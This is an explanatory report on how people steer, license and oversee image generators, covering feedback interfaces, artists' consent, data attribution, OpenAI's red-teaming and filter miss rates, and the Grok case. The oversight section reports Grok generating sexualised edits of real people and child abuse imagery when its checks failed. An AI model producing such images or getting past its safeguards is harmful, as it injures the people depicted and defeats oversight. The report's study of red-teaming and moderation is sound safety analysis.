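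Abuzuraiq and Pasquier argue that personal models strengthen artists' sense of agency and ownership. This is plausible, since choosing the training pictures is a creative decision, but they base the argument on existing practice and didn't test it with users. An adapted large model also isn't wholly the artist's own, because it still relies on what it learned from other people's pictures.

### Learning from clicks during a session

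Someone who can't describe the picture they want may still recognise it. *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for such users, called hierarchical relevance feedback. The user types a short prompt, and the system makes a varied set of pictures. The user clicks "like" or "dislike" on each one, and the system uses the clicks to write the next prompt. Unlike the training on many people's preferences described earlier, this method leaves the image model's weights unchanged.

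Clicks are ambiguous because a user may like one picture for its composition and another for its colours. The system therefore considers each feature separately. A vision-language model first labels every picture using a fixed list of features, which the researchers refined with five senior photographers. For each possible value of a feature, such as "watercolour" for style, the system then calculates an odds ratio:

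odds ratio = (liked with it × disliked without it) / (disliked with it × liked without it)

A ratio above 1 suggests that the user likes the value, and one below 1 suggests the opposite. The system adds up the counts over all rounds, starting each at 1 so that it never divides by zero. It also gives each round a weight:

weight = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Here e is the share of the round's pictures that have the value. If all or none of them are watercolours, the clicks give no information about whether the user likes watercolour, and the weight is zero. The weight is highest when half are watercolours.

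Suppose the first round has ten pictures, of which the user likes four:

| Style | Liked | Disliked | Odds ratio | Chance of use in a new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watercolour | 3 | 1 | 5.90 | 85% |
| Oil painting | 1 | 2 | 0.85 | 12% |
| Photograph | 0 | 3 | 0.22 | 3% |

The last column is each style's odds ratio divided by the total. The system picks a style at random using these probabilities, so it mostly makes watercolours but occasionally uses another style.

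Features with a natural order, such as brightness, need a different calculation. If a user likes medium brightness (0.5) and rejects both very dark (0.1) and very bright (0.9) pictures, the liked and disliked pictures have the same average brightness. The system instead measures how far each picture's brightness is from the average of the liked ones. If the disliked pictures are clearly further away, it chooses new values near that average. Otherwise it picks a brightness at random.

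A language model then combines the chosen values with the user's original subject in a prompt of 30 to 80 words, and the next round begins. The hierarchy in the name refers to the order in which the system settles features, from overall ones such as style, through composition and colour, to details such as texture.

Fifteen people tested the system. In one experiment, each tried to reproduce ten target pictures, which stayed in view. They had up to 15 rounds per target, and a session that never satisfied them counted as 15. The researchers compared the system with APPO, in which a language model interprets the clicks as a whole, and with automatic prompt rewriting without clicks. They also removed parts of their own system:

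| Method | Rounds | Similarity to target (CLIP) | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting without clicks | 15.00 | 0.791 | 6.78 |
| APPO | 13.93 | 0.831 | 6.82 |
| Hierarchical relevance feedback | 11.20 | 0.865 | 6.92 |
| Without weights for rounds | 12.93 | 0.833 | 6.95 |
| Without memory of earlier rounds | 14.20 | 0.820 | 6.90 |
| Without the hierarchy | 14.63 | 0.755 | 7.05 |

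The version without the hierarchy made the pictures with the highest aesthetic score, but they were the least like the target, so a developer who used only that score would have chosen the version that was worst at giving people what they asked for.

In a second experiment, the participants pursued their own ideas without a target. They again needed fewer rounds than with APPO, and reported a lower workload and better support for creativity.

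Some of the conditions favoured the system. The researchers made the targets with the same image model, so participants never had to aim for a picture it couldn't produce. They also told participants to keep their preferences stable, but Yan and Cheng argue that people's goals often form as they work. The system also can't learn a preference for a feature that isn't on its fixed list, and eleven rounds of clicking is a lot for one picture.

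### Asking questions and widening the choice

Wen and colleagues' system, Adaptive Prompt Elicitation, asks the user questions and illustrates each possible answer with a picture. To choose a question, it has a language model generate many complete versions of what the user might want. If half are photographs and half are drawings, answering a question about style would remove one bit of uncertainty. If 95% have daylight, answering a question about lighting would remove only about 0.29 bits on average. The system multiplies each feature's uncertainty by its estimated importance and asks about the feature with the highest result.

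The researchers gave each of 128 people one of eight design tasks, such as making a logo or a poster, and up to 15 minutes to do it. Half used the system and half wrote their own prompts. Participants used four measures to rate how well they could get what they wanted, for a maximum total of 28. The average total was 21.84 with the system, 19.8% higher than the 18.23 without it. Reported workload didn't differ significantly between the two groups. People who used image generators less than once a week seemed to gain the most, but the difference between them and regular users could easily be due to chance.

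Participants found only about 53% of the questions useful. They wrote their own answer instead of choosing a suggested one in fewer than 5% of cases, which could mean that the suggestions were good or that typing was too much trouble. A few participants felt constrained by the options.

The options may also have changed what people wanted. The participant who asked for a bedroom ended up with pastel murals and pop art, which the request hadn't mentioned. Users may give a high rating at the end because the system found what they wanted, or because they came to like what it suggested.

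POET, an earlier system, tries to widen the choice instead. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POET*, start from the observation that pictures made from one prompt tend to look alike in ways the user didn't ask for. The system works as follows:

1. The image model makes ten pictures from the user's prompt.
2. The program searches for the words that best match the whole set. For "An ancient artist is composing a piece of work", it found "considering experienced beard apostle writing", which shows that the model kept drawing bearded old men.
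3. A language model rewrites the prompt to vary those features, for example with a young Egyptian woman or a young male sculptor.
4. A filter favours versions whose pictures fit the user's prompt but not the words found in step 2.

On an automatic measure of variety from 0 to 1, the image model scored 0.24 by itself and 0.48 with POET. Rewriting the prompts without first looking for similarities gave 0.41, so most of the gain came from the rewriting.

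Han and colleagues tested POET with 28 people on four tasks: a coffee-machine advertisement, a travel poster, a video-game character and the interior of a flat. Participants first rated how much the two pictures in each pair differed, using a seven-point scale. POET's pairs scored about 1.9 points higher for the advertisement and 3.0 points higher for the interior, with the other two tasks in between.

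Participants then wrote their own prompts and revised them up to five times. They rated their satisfaction 0.60 points higher out of 7 with POET than with the ordinary model. They also needed 0.86 fewer rounds with POET, but the evidence for this was weak (p < 0.1). When both systems could also learn from each person's ratings and favourite pictures, satisfaction was 0.65 points higher with POET and participants needed 1.35 fewer rounds, with much stronger evidence for the reduction in rounds.

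The tasks suited a tool that adds variety, since the instructions asked for things like "a range of users" and a flat that would appeal to different tenants, but some participants didn't want more variety. One preferred a male-looking superhero because it would be familiar to more people. Others objected to pictures that looked unrealistic or showed odd situations. For example, one noticed people using a coffee machine at a picnic.

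### Whether more control helps

These studies give decent evidence that better ways of steering make people more satisfied with the results, but weaker evidence that they reduce effort. Fewer rounds don't necessarily mean less work, because each round may require more decisions, and Wen and colleagues found no significant difference in workload. Variety can also conflict with the other goals. A system that adapts to one person's taste narrows the range of pictures by design, and POET's wider range made some results less realistic or less faithful to the prompt.

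Unlike these three user studies, *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) measured whether people felt that the picture was theirs. The paper's system, from Google DeepMind, shows users how it has interpreted a prompt before it makes anything. It displays an editable diagram that separates the objects the user named from those the AI added, and asks multiple-choice questions about details. Users can leave any answer to the AI.

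Eight of the company's employees tried the system on text, images and video for half an hour. They then rated its effect on four feelings, where 1 meant diminished, 3 unchanged and 5 increased:

| Feeling | Meaning | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Being in control of one's actions and their results | 4.09 |
| Control | Being able to direct the creative process | 3.89 |
| Ownership | The work being one's own | 3.22 |
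| Authorship | Being willing to claim public credit | 2.75 |

Half of the participants felt strong ownership, while others felt little or none, a split that the average doesn't show. One participant in the second group had chosen from the system's options at every step and ended up unsure whether the result was what they had originally wanted. Another thought they would have felt more ownership if they had started with their own idea. The study had only eight participants and no comparison group, so the averages are weak evidence about artists in general. But they show that people can feel more in control without feeling more like the author.

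Research on writing supports this. According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), Draxler and colleagues found that people felt more ownership of AI-generated text when they had more influence over it, but that personalising the text wasn't enough by itself. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) cites a study by Joshi and Vogel in which people who wrote longer prompts for AI-assisted fiction kept more of their sense of ownership. If this also holds for images, a tool that saves people effort could leave them more satisfied but feeling less like authors.

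How the person spends their effort probably matters too. Participants in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) felt like authors when they directed the AI, adjusted what it did and decided what to keep. One described AI help as a task they assigned and still controlled. Some also wanted to decide whether the AI intervened at all.

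The right kind of control therefore depends on what the picture is for. A shop owner who needs an advertisement by the afternoon may be happy to click through a few questions. An illustrator who plans to sign the picture may prefer to draw the sketch and repaint the tablet, even if it takes longer.

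## Artists' control over the use of their work in training

An illustrator who makes a picture with an image model also relies on everyone whose pictures were used to train it. Many of those people don't know their work was used, and most never rate the model's outputs or guide its behavior, even though some now compete with it for commissions.

### Consent, credit and compensation

Artists usually demand consent, credit and compensation. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, define consent as free and informed agreement to the use of one's work in training. Credit means openly acknowledging the contribution, and compensation means money or some other benefit. A developer can meet one demand and ignore the others, for example by paying artists without getting their consent.

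Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 people for about an hour each: seven artists or designers, six writers and seven programmers. Almost all wanted developers to ask before training on their work. All wanted payment, though many employees thought their salary covered it for as long as they stayed in the job.

Some of the artists wanted credit, but others thought that nobody would know their name or that the credit belonged to their employer. Some didn't want their name attached to results they couldn't control, such as propaganda by a far-right group.

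Consent also depended on the circumstances. One programmer was fairly comfortable with training while the tools were weak, but expected to be much more reluctant once they threatened future jobs. Another said that employees couldn't really refuse, because the company owned their code. Payment would not resolve every objection, since one designer didn't mind a model learning from work done for an employer but never wanted anyone to profit from personal projects.

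The researchers found participants through personal contacts and the freelancing site Fiverr. The participants' average age was under 29, and only seven worked in visual art or design. The interviews are therefore good evidence of the range of views, but not of how common each one is.

In *Understanding artists’ perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness*, Lovato, Zimmerman and Karson (2025) report a larger survey, with a sample of 459 artists designed to reflect the demographics of working artists in the United States. Over 80% said developers should have to disclose in detail which artworks they trained their models on. Sixty-one percent saw generative AI as a threat to the art workforce and 44% saw it as a positive development for art, with 22% holding both views.

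Half of the survey respondents did not require payment for the use of their work in training, but all the interviewees wanted it. The interviewees were all creative professionals, which may explain some of the difference. The survey respondents also strongly opposed for-profit companies benefiting from their art, so many seem to object more to someone else selling their work than to sharing it. Photographers and designers were more favourable to AI than sculptors and craftspeople.

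Disclosure matters for all three demands because artists who don't know that a model was trained on their work can't object or ask for credit or payment.

### Removing an artist's style from a model

An artist may find out that their work was used only after training has finished. By then, the effect of any one picture is mixed into the model's weights, and retraining from scratch for every objection would cost far too much. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) presents a cheaper method, a form of *concept removal*, which changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a given style, object or person.

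The method trains the model to respond to a target phrase as it would to a more general one, called the anchor. One of the test cases was Greg Rutkowski, a living painter whose style Stable Diffusion could imitate by name:

1. The researchers collect 200 prompts for ordinary paintings, such as "a painting of a boat on the water".
2. The model makes 1,000 pictures from these prompts.
3. The program copies each prompt and adds "in the style of Greg Rutkowski".
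4. It adds noise to one of the pictures, and the model predicts that noise twice, once with each version of the prompt.
5. It adjusts the weights so that the prediction with the artist's name moves towards the prediction without it.

The loss is the average over many pictures and noise levels of

w_t × ‖Φ(x_t, anchor prompt, t) − Φ(x_t, target prompt, t)‖

Here Φ is the model's noise prediction for the noisy picture x_t, and w_t is a weight for the noise level t. Suppose at one point in the picture the model predicts 0.3 for the plain prompt, which is the anchor, and 0.5 when the prompt names Rutkowski. Training pulls the 0.5 towards 0.3. The program treats the anchor prediction as fixed, since otherwise the model could close the gap by making ordinary paintings look more like Rutkowski's. Training also continues on the plain prompts with the ordinary loss, so that the model still draws normal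 paintings.

As an alternative, the researchers trained the model to do badly on pictures of the target. This damaged related concepts, and longer training eventually produced noisy images.

Their own method took about five minutes per concept. They tested it on the styles of Van Gogh, Dalí, Monet and Rutkowski, and the model then drew similar scenes without the distinctive style. It also worked on memorised training images. For eight prompts that tended to reproduce such an image, the share of near-copies fell from an average of 60% to 0.3%. Removal can be incomplete, and it sometimes slightly degrades similar styles, as removing Van Gogh's did to Monet's.

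In Carnegie Mellon University's *Addressing Copyright, Compensation Issues in Generative AI* (2023), Kumari presents the method as an option for artists who want to opt out at any time. However, it only changes how the model responds to the artist's name in a prompt. The model may still use what it learned from the artist's pictures when it answers other requests. The method also needs a phrase that the model associates with the artist, which a little-known illustrator may not have.

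### What it means for a training image to matter

Credit and payment require a different tool, *data attribution*, which estimates how much each training image contributed to a generated one. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of training images as influential if a model retrained from scratch without them could no longer make the same picture. Researchers can test this because two models trained separately on the same data make nearly the same picture from the same starting noise. If the picture changes a lot after retraining, the removed images probably mattered.

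The training images that most resemble a generated image are not necessarily the ones that influenced it most, though they are much easier to find. If the training data contains a thousand near-identical photographs of a red bus, removing the one most like a generated bus will change almost nothing. A photograph of a lorry might matter more if it is the only one taken from the same angle as the generated image.

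Retraining is the most direct test of an attribution method, but it is practical only for fairly small models. In *Ensuring Data Ownership in Generative Visual Models*, Zhu describes a way to build tests with known answers for a large model. The team fine-tuned each copy of Stable Diffusion to link a new keyword to one image or a few works by one artist. Any picture made with that keyword must be influenced by those images, so a good attribution method should pick them out from a large collection of others. The team trained about 18,000 such models and collected about 4 million samples.

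However, fine-tuning gives a few images unusually strong influence, and the test does not account for what the original training data contributed. A method could do well on it and still perform poorly on an ordinary image from a model without this fine-tuning. *TrueMuse* (2026) applies the same idea to music, using models fine-tuned on known recordings.

### Finding influential images by unlearning

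Testing every training image separately would mean removing each one from the model in turn. Wang and colleagues reverse the problem and remove the generated picture instead:

1. The program changes the model's weights to increase its error on the generated picture.
2. It measures the model's error on every training image before and after this change.
3. It ranks the training images by how much their error rose.

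The change to the weights is

new weights = old weights + (α/N) × F⁻¹ × gradient of the error on the generated picture

where α sets the size of the step and N is the number of training images. F is the Fisher information, which roughly measures how much the model's performance on its training data depends on each weight. Multiplying by its inverse protects the weights that other pictures rely on. Without this protection, the method did no better than picking images at random.

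Suppose the error on a photograph of a bus rises from 0.100 to 0.130, and the error on a photograph of a cat rises from 0.100 to 0.101. Their scores are the increases, 0.030 and 0.001, so the bus photograph ranks far higher. The reasoning is that if the model can't forget the generated picture without also getting worse at the bus photograph, the two probably depend on the same knowledge.

On a subset of the tests with known answers, unlearning performed about as well as similarity measures tuned for the task when the fine-tuning images showed an object. It performed much better than those measures when the images shared an artist's style, which is the more relevant case for compensating artists.

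### Faster methods and how accurate they are

Attribution by unlearning has to check every training image again for each generated picture, which took 2.28 hours per picture with about 100,000 training images. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture, so attribution could cost far more than the sale brings in.

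They solved this by running an improved version of the slow method on 5,000 generated pictures and training a small network to predict its rankings. The network turns each image into a list of numbers. A generated picture's list is close to those of the training images that influenced it, so a quick search can find them.

To check the results, the researchers took 110 generated pictures, removed the 1,000 training images that each method ranked highest for each picture, and retrained the model. A bigger rise in the new model's error on the generated picture means that the method chose more influential images:

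| How the images were chosen | Time per picture | Rise in error (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 3.46 |
| Similar pixels | 0.6 seconds | 3.64 |
| Similar CLIP features | 0.01 seconds | 4.69 |
| Similar DINO features | 0.01 seconds | 5.60 |
| Unlearning | 2.28 hours | 6.75 |
| Improved unlearning | 2.28 hours | 7.13 |
| Fast method | 0.02 seconds | 6.44 |

DINO is a network that learned to recognise visual patterns without labels. It achieved a little under 60% of the best method's improvement over random choice, while matching pixels was barely better than random. The fast method achieved about 80% of the best method's improvement at roughly 400,000 times the speed. The researchers also applied the fast method to Stable Diffusion. Retraining a model that large was too expensive, so they could only check how well the fast method predicted the slow method's rankings, which might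 be wrong.

In September, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) published two further methods in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*. TID uses gradients, rather than retraining, to estimate how much the model's denoising predictions for a generated picture would change if a given training image were missing. TIDE is a small network that learns to reproduce TID's rankings from the image model's internal activity and runs in milliseconds.

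The researchers removed the top-ranked 2% of training images for each generated picture, pooled these removals, retrained the model and made the pictures again. They report the chance that a picture changed more after these removals than after random ones, so 0.5 is no better than random and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Artworks (ArtBench-10) | Everyday scenes (MS-COCO) |
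|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| DINO similarity | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MUCS, a recent unlearning method | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| TID | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| TIDE | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Similarity is a particularly poor guide for artworks, though it does nearly as well as TIDE for everyday scenes. All of these models are small by commercial standards, and TIDE needs new training for each image model and dataset. The test shows only that the chosen images mattered as a group, not how much each one mattered, which is information that a payment scheme needs.

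### Splitting a fee

Suppose a client buys a generated picture and the service sets aside $10 for three artists whose work contributed. The simplest rule is

payment = $10 × artist's score / sum of all scores

The payments then depend heavily on how good the scores are:

| Artist | Original scores | Two scores off by 0.15 | Same ranking, different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50, so $5.00 | 0.35, so $3.50 | 0.90, so $9.00 |
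| Ben | 0.30, so $3.00 | 0.45, so $4.50 | 0.08, so $0.80 |
| Chloe | 0.20, so $2.00 | 0.20, so $2.00 | 0.02, so $0.20 |

A moderate error is enough to rank Ben above Ana. Even when two methods produce the same ranking, Chloe could get $2.00 under one and 20 cents under the other. The fast method from 2025 learns only rankings, so it couldn't determine these payments.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, propose a contract for musicians that allows for this uncertainty:

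payment = fixed fee + royalty rate × revenue attributed to the artist

royalty rate = informativeness / risk aversion, kept between 0 and 1

Informativeness is how much an artist's true contribution rises, on average, when the measured score rises by one unit. With ordinary random errors, it runs from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. Risk aversion is how strongly the artist prefers a steady income.

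If Ana's risk aversion is 2 and the informativeness is 0.8, the royalty rate is 0.4. The error that cost Ana $1.50 under the simple rule now costs 60 cents. If the informativeness is 0.05, the rate is 0.025 and the error costs about 4 cents, but almost all of Ana's pay is then a fixed fee that hardly reflects what Ana contributed.

Current scores seem closer to the second case. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a music generator on 22 artists' catalogues, then retrained it without each catalogue in turn to measure that catalogue's actual contribution. They compared these results with the scores from two attribution methods. At most one of the 22 artists had scores precise enough for a royalty to work better than a fixed fee. The two methods were about equally good at ranking, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly 1,000. A uniform difference in scale would cancel out in the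 simple rule, but the methods also gave several artists scores with opposite signs, which rescaling can't fix.

These results come from music and from older attribution methods, so the newest image methods may do better. But Liu and colleagues warn that attribution scores alone don't establish that a model copied someone's work or that anyone is entitled to payment.

### When influence is spread over millions of images

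Even perfectly accurate influence scores might lead to trivial payments. Zhu shows five pictures from Stable Diffusion with estimated shares of influence across 400 million training images. The most influential training image had a share of about 2.2% for one picture and only 0.19% for another. If a service charged 10 cents per picture and gave all of it to the artists, the owner of an image with a 0.19% share would need more than 5,000 such sales to earn a dollar.

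Paying for whole catalogues, as Zhang and colleagues propose, makes the sums larger and easier to administer. Prolific artists could also earn a significant amount if a popular service is heavily used. For everyone else, a fixed fee for inclusion in the training data is probably more practical than a royalty on each picture. None of this weakens the case for consent, because an artist can reasonably refuse to take part however small their share would be.

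Overlap between artists is harder to deal with. Suppose two photographers supply almost identical pictures of a lighthouse. Removing either photographer's work changes little, so each gets a score near zero, but removing both might leave the model unable to draw that lighthouse. The *Shapley value*, a standard answer from economics, averages what each person adds to every possible group of the others. An exact calculation for three artists needs models trained on eight combinations, and one for 22 artists needs over four million. Scaling up to billions of images is an open problem for attribution methods that measure cause rather than resemblance, according to *Content ARCs* (2025). The faster methods need much less computation, but they rank images one at a time and don't solve the problem of overlap.

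### Opt-out and opt-in

Under an *opt-out* rule, a developer may use a work unless its owner objects. Under an *opt-in* rule, the developer needs permission first.

The European Union mostly uses an opt-out system. Its 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of works, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For work published online, the reservation must be machine-readable. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training content. This summary is less than the detailed disclosure most of Lovato and colleagues' respondents wanted.

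In the United States, the main question is whether training counts as fair use, an exception to copyright that courts apply case by case. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, although one of them held that fair use did not cover Anthropic's library of pirated copies. In Britain, the High Court ruled in November 2025 that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training, so the court did not decide whether the training was lawful. These rulings left the position of visual artists unsettled.

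Credit has a separate legal basis. Kyi and colleagues note that most countries protect a creator's right to be named as the source of a work, but that this right isn't generally enforceable under US law.

The strongest objection to opt-out is that it gives artists all the work. They have to find out who is training on their pictures, object to each developer in the right format, and hope that nobody has reposted the pictures elsewhere without the objection. Concept removal helps when an artist objects after training, but someone still has to request it for each artist. Artists can also use Glaze, which subtly alters their pictures to stop models from learning their style, but this adds to their work.

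Licensed datasets move much of this work to the companies. According to *Who Owns the Output?* (2025), Getty worked with Nvidia on a model trained only on Getty's licensed photographs. Shutterstock pays contributors 20% of the revenue from licensing their images for AI training, but contributors who don't want to take part still have to opt out. A licence between two companies doesn't prove that the photographers agreed to AI training, especially if they signed their contracts before image generators existed.

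Opt-in fits the idea of consent better than opt-out does. Its main drawbacks are that asking millions of people is slow and that requiring it would favour companies that already own large picture libraries. Zhu sees attribution as a way to encourage artists to opt in, because they have more reason to agree if they can expect a share of the income. When attribution scores are as uncertain as those for music, a developer could more safely promise a fixed fee than a share.

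People also disagree about how long permission should last. Kumari and colleagues think creators should be able to withdraw their work at any time. Kyi and colleagues recommend asking for permission again as the technology advances, but don't think a later refusal should force developers to remove work from models they have already trained. This is easier for developers, but it gives little protection to the programmer who agreed while the tools were weak.

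Opt-in also doesn't help much when an artist can't afford to say no. Kyi and colleagues therefore suggest that groups such as works councils could give or refuse consent for their members, and that unions or professional associations could set standard rates and model contracts. Freelancers would find this hardest to organise, because US competition law generally prevents them from bargaining collectively.

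## Human oversight before release and during use

Ratings, clicks and licences shape what an image model tends to produce, but they don't let anyone stop a particular image. Stopping one requires human oversight, which is people's ability to understand, check, correct or stop a system before release and during use. Even a well-tuned model needs oversight, because a model that almost never produces a harmful image will still do so regularly if enough people use it.

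OpenAI's image generators are a good example because the company publishes *system cards*, which report a model's risks, tests and safeguards. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers the version released in September 2026. Images 2.6 followed in November.

### Testing before release

In *red-teaming*, testers try to make a model misbehave before its release. OpenAI had outside testers do this by hand for its GPT-4o image generator in 2025, then turned their attempts into an automated test. The results in the Images 2.5 card all come from automated tests. OpenAI designed prompts to draw out prohibited images, and software judged the outputs. OpenAI warns that these judgements may contain errors.

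OpenAI also tested whether the model could help someone with a biological or cyber attack. It gave the image model exam questions written for language models, told it to draw a picture containing its reasoning and a final answer, and graded only the answer. Neither version of the model reached the level that OpenAI calls "High", but the company applied the biological safeguards for that level anyway. A model could fail this test by garbling the lettering of a correct answer, though a garbled answer wouldn't be much use to an attacker either.

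### The decision to release

OpenAI decides for itself whether the results are good enough. The card gives no error rate for prohibited images above which OpenAI would have delayed the release, so outsiders can't tell whether the test could have changed the decision.

A developer can also release a model in stages. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes an initial release of the video model through limited invitations. The company blocked all video uploads, restricted uploads of photorealistic pictures of people, and set strict limits on content involving minors. Such restrictions limit the harm from mistakes while the developer learns how people use the model, and they are easier to loosen later than to impose after something has gone wrong.

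### Automatic checks and their error rates

Once the model is in use, software checks each request at three points:

1. A language model reads the request and refuses it if it breaks OpenAI's policy.
2. A second model checks all the text and images that go into the image generator. It considers them together, because a harmless photograph and a short instruction can add up to a malicious edit.
3. The same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

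No person takes part in these steps. People wrote the policy, but AI judges apply it, so staff are at most on the loop.

These are the results for Sunburst, the more detailed of the two Images 2.5 models:

| Type of prompt | Safe image | Blocked | Prohibited image got through | Missed, as a share of blocked and missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
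| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, measures the checks better because it leaves out prompts that led to safe images, where there was nothing to catch. By this measure, the checks missed more than a fifth for wrongdoing. The true share could be higher, because some blocked requests might have led to harmless images.

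These percentages are based on small samples. The wrongdoing figures are consistent with a test of about 245 prompts, with 7 prohibited images getting through. No prohibited images got through for extremism, but those figures are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts, and a true failure rate of 7% could produce the same result.

According to Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), a news report in Arabic, OpenAI tested Images 2.6 on 3,077 difficult prompts. Prohibited images got through 1.72% of the time with Sunburst and 2.14% with Flare, the faster model. OpenAI found no statistically significant overall difference from Images 2.5, so the higher figures aren't evidence that the safeguards got worse. Images 2.6 also makes animated GIFs, which are harder to check because the movement can be unacceptable even when every frame is acceptable.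 OpenAI set stricter limits for some GIFs but says such violations are still difficult to detect.

The Images 2.5 card does not report how often the checks refuse harmless requests, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. An illustrator who draws surgery for a medical textbook would want to know that figure.

### How much people can review

People mostly get involved after software has flagged something. OpenAI combines automated detection with human reviewers to look for biological misuse, and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of it. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes a similar arrangement, in which software compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn checks for new ones. A Child Safety Team reports the cases.

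Generative models produce too much for people to check everything. Users create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to company figures reported by Mediasat. If software flagged 0.1% of them for human review and each took 30 seconds, the reviews would take about 33,000 hours a week. The 0.1% and the 30 seconds are assumptions, since OpenAI publishes neither figure.

- 0.1% of 4 billion is 4 million images a week.
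- At 30 seconds each, they take about 33,300 hours.
- At 40 hours per person, that is about 830 full-time reviewers.

A large company could afford 830 reviewers. But it would need about 33,000 if the software flagged 1% of images and each took two minutes to review. Reviewing every image for 30 seconds would take more than 800,000 reviewers.

Most flagged images would probably be harmless. Suppose one image in 100,000 is seriously harmful, and the software flags 95% of those along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then see 38,000 harmful images a week among about 4 million false alarms. Someone who cleared 120 images an hour would find roughly one real case in that time, which is a good recipe for clicking "approve" without looking. (The 1.72% error rate can't replace these assumptions, because it comes from prompts designed to cause trouble, not from ordinary use.)

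### Reports, appeals and marks

User reports can catch images that the filters miss, but only after someone has seen them. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Manipulated sexual images of eight members were online at the time, and 22 members appeared on pages that linked to tools for making such images. Shultz and colleagues criticize EU rules for leaving victims to find and report the images themselves and for setting no fixed deadline for removal. The United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours.

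Under the EU's Digital Services Act, most online platforms must let users appeal moderation decisions. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these appeals, which can't be left entirely to software. This gives human reviewers real power over individual cases, but only when a user appeals.

Marks on a generated image help people who see it later recognize that it came from AI. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. A screenshot can remove the metadata, but the watermark is part of the image itself. Neither prevents harm to someone who appears in a sexual image without consent, since the image can humiliate them even if everyone knows it is fake.

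### The Grok case

Just before Christmas 2025, the chatbot Grok gained an "edit image" button that worked on any picture on Elon Musk's social network X, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. Some users had it undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok that were published between 25 December and 1 January, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). It found people in "minimal attire" in 53%. Of those images, 81% showed people who appeared to be women, and 2% showed people whom an AI model judged to be 18 or younger. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

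X first placed the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's statement that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The threat of punishment may deter some users, but it doesn't prevent Grok from generating the images.

The clearest gap was in Grok's automatic checks, which did not effectively block edits that undressed real people. In mid-January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, says that xAI, the company behind Grok (now called SpaceXAI), also blocked the standalone Grok service from generating such images. But CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports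 that Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images, even when users said that the people in them had not consented.

X also seems to have failed to assess the risk. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the dangers their services create, but Vergnolle found that X's three risk reports never assessed Grok and rated child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Mann (2026) explains in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that UK law requires a platform to update its risk assessment before any significant change to its service, which would presumably include adding a button that edits anyone's photographs.

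Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January 2026 into whether X had met this duty and others. Nine months later, it had gathered extensive evidence on X's risk assessment, reporting tools and moderation decisions, but had not reached even a provisional view. The public documents show what the companies changed, but don't yet establish that X broke UK law. If it did, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

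Separately, the investigation found that some pornography on X was accessible to accounts that had not passed an age check, and X has since restricted it. Ofcom could not investigate how people created illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because UK law has gaps in how it covers chatbots. The restrictions on that service came from discussions with the company, which later also blocked UK users from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image generator.

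### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, its best-known rule on human oversight, covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but not most image generators. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

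These duties are not yet in force. Amendments adopted in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

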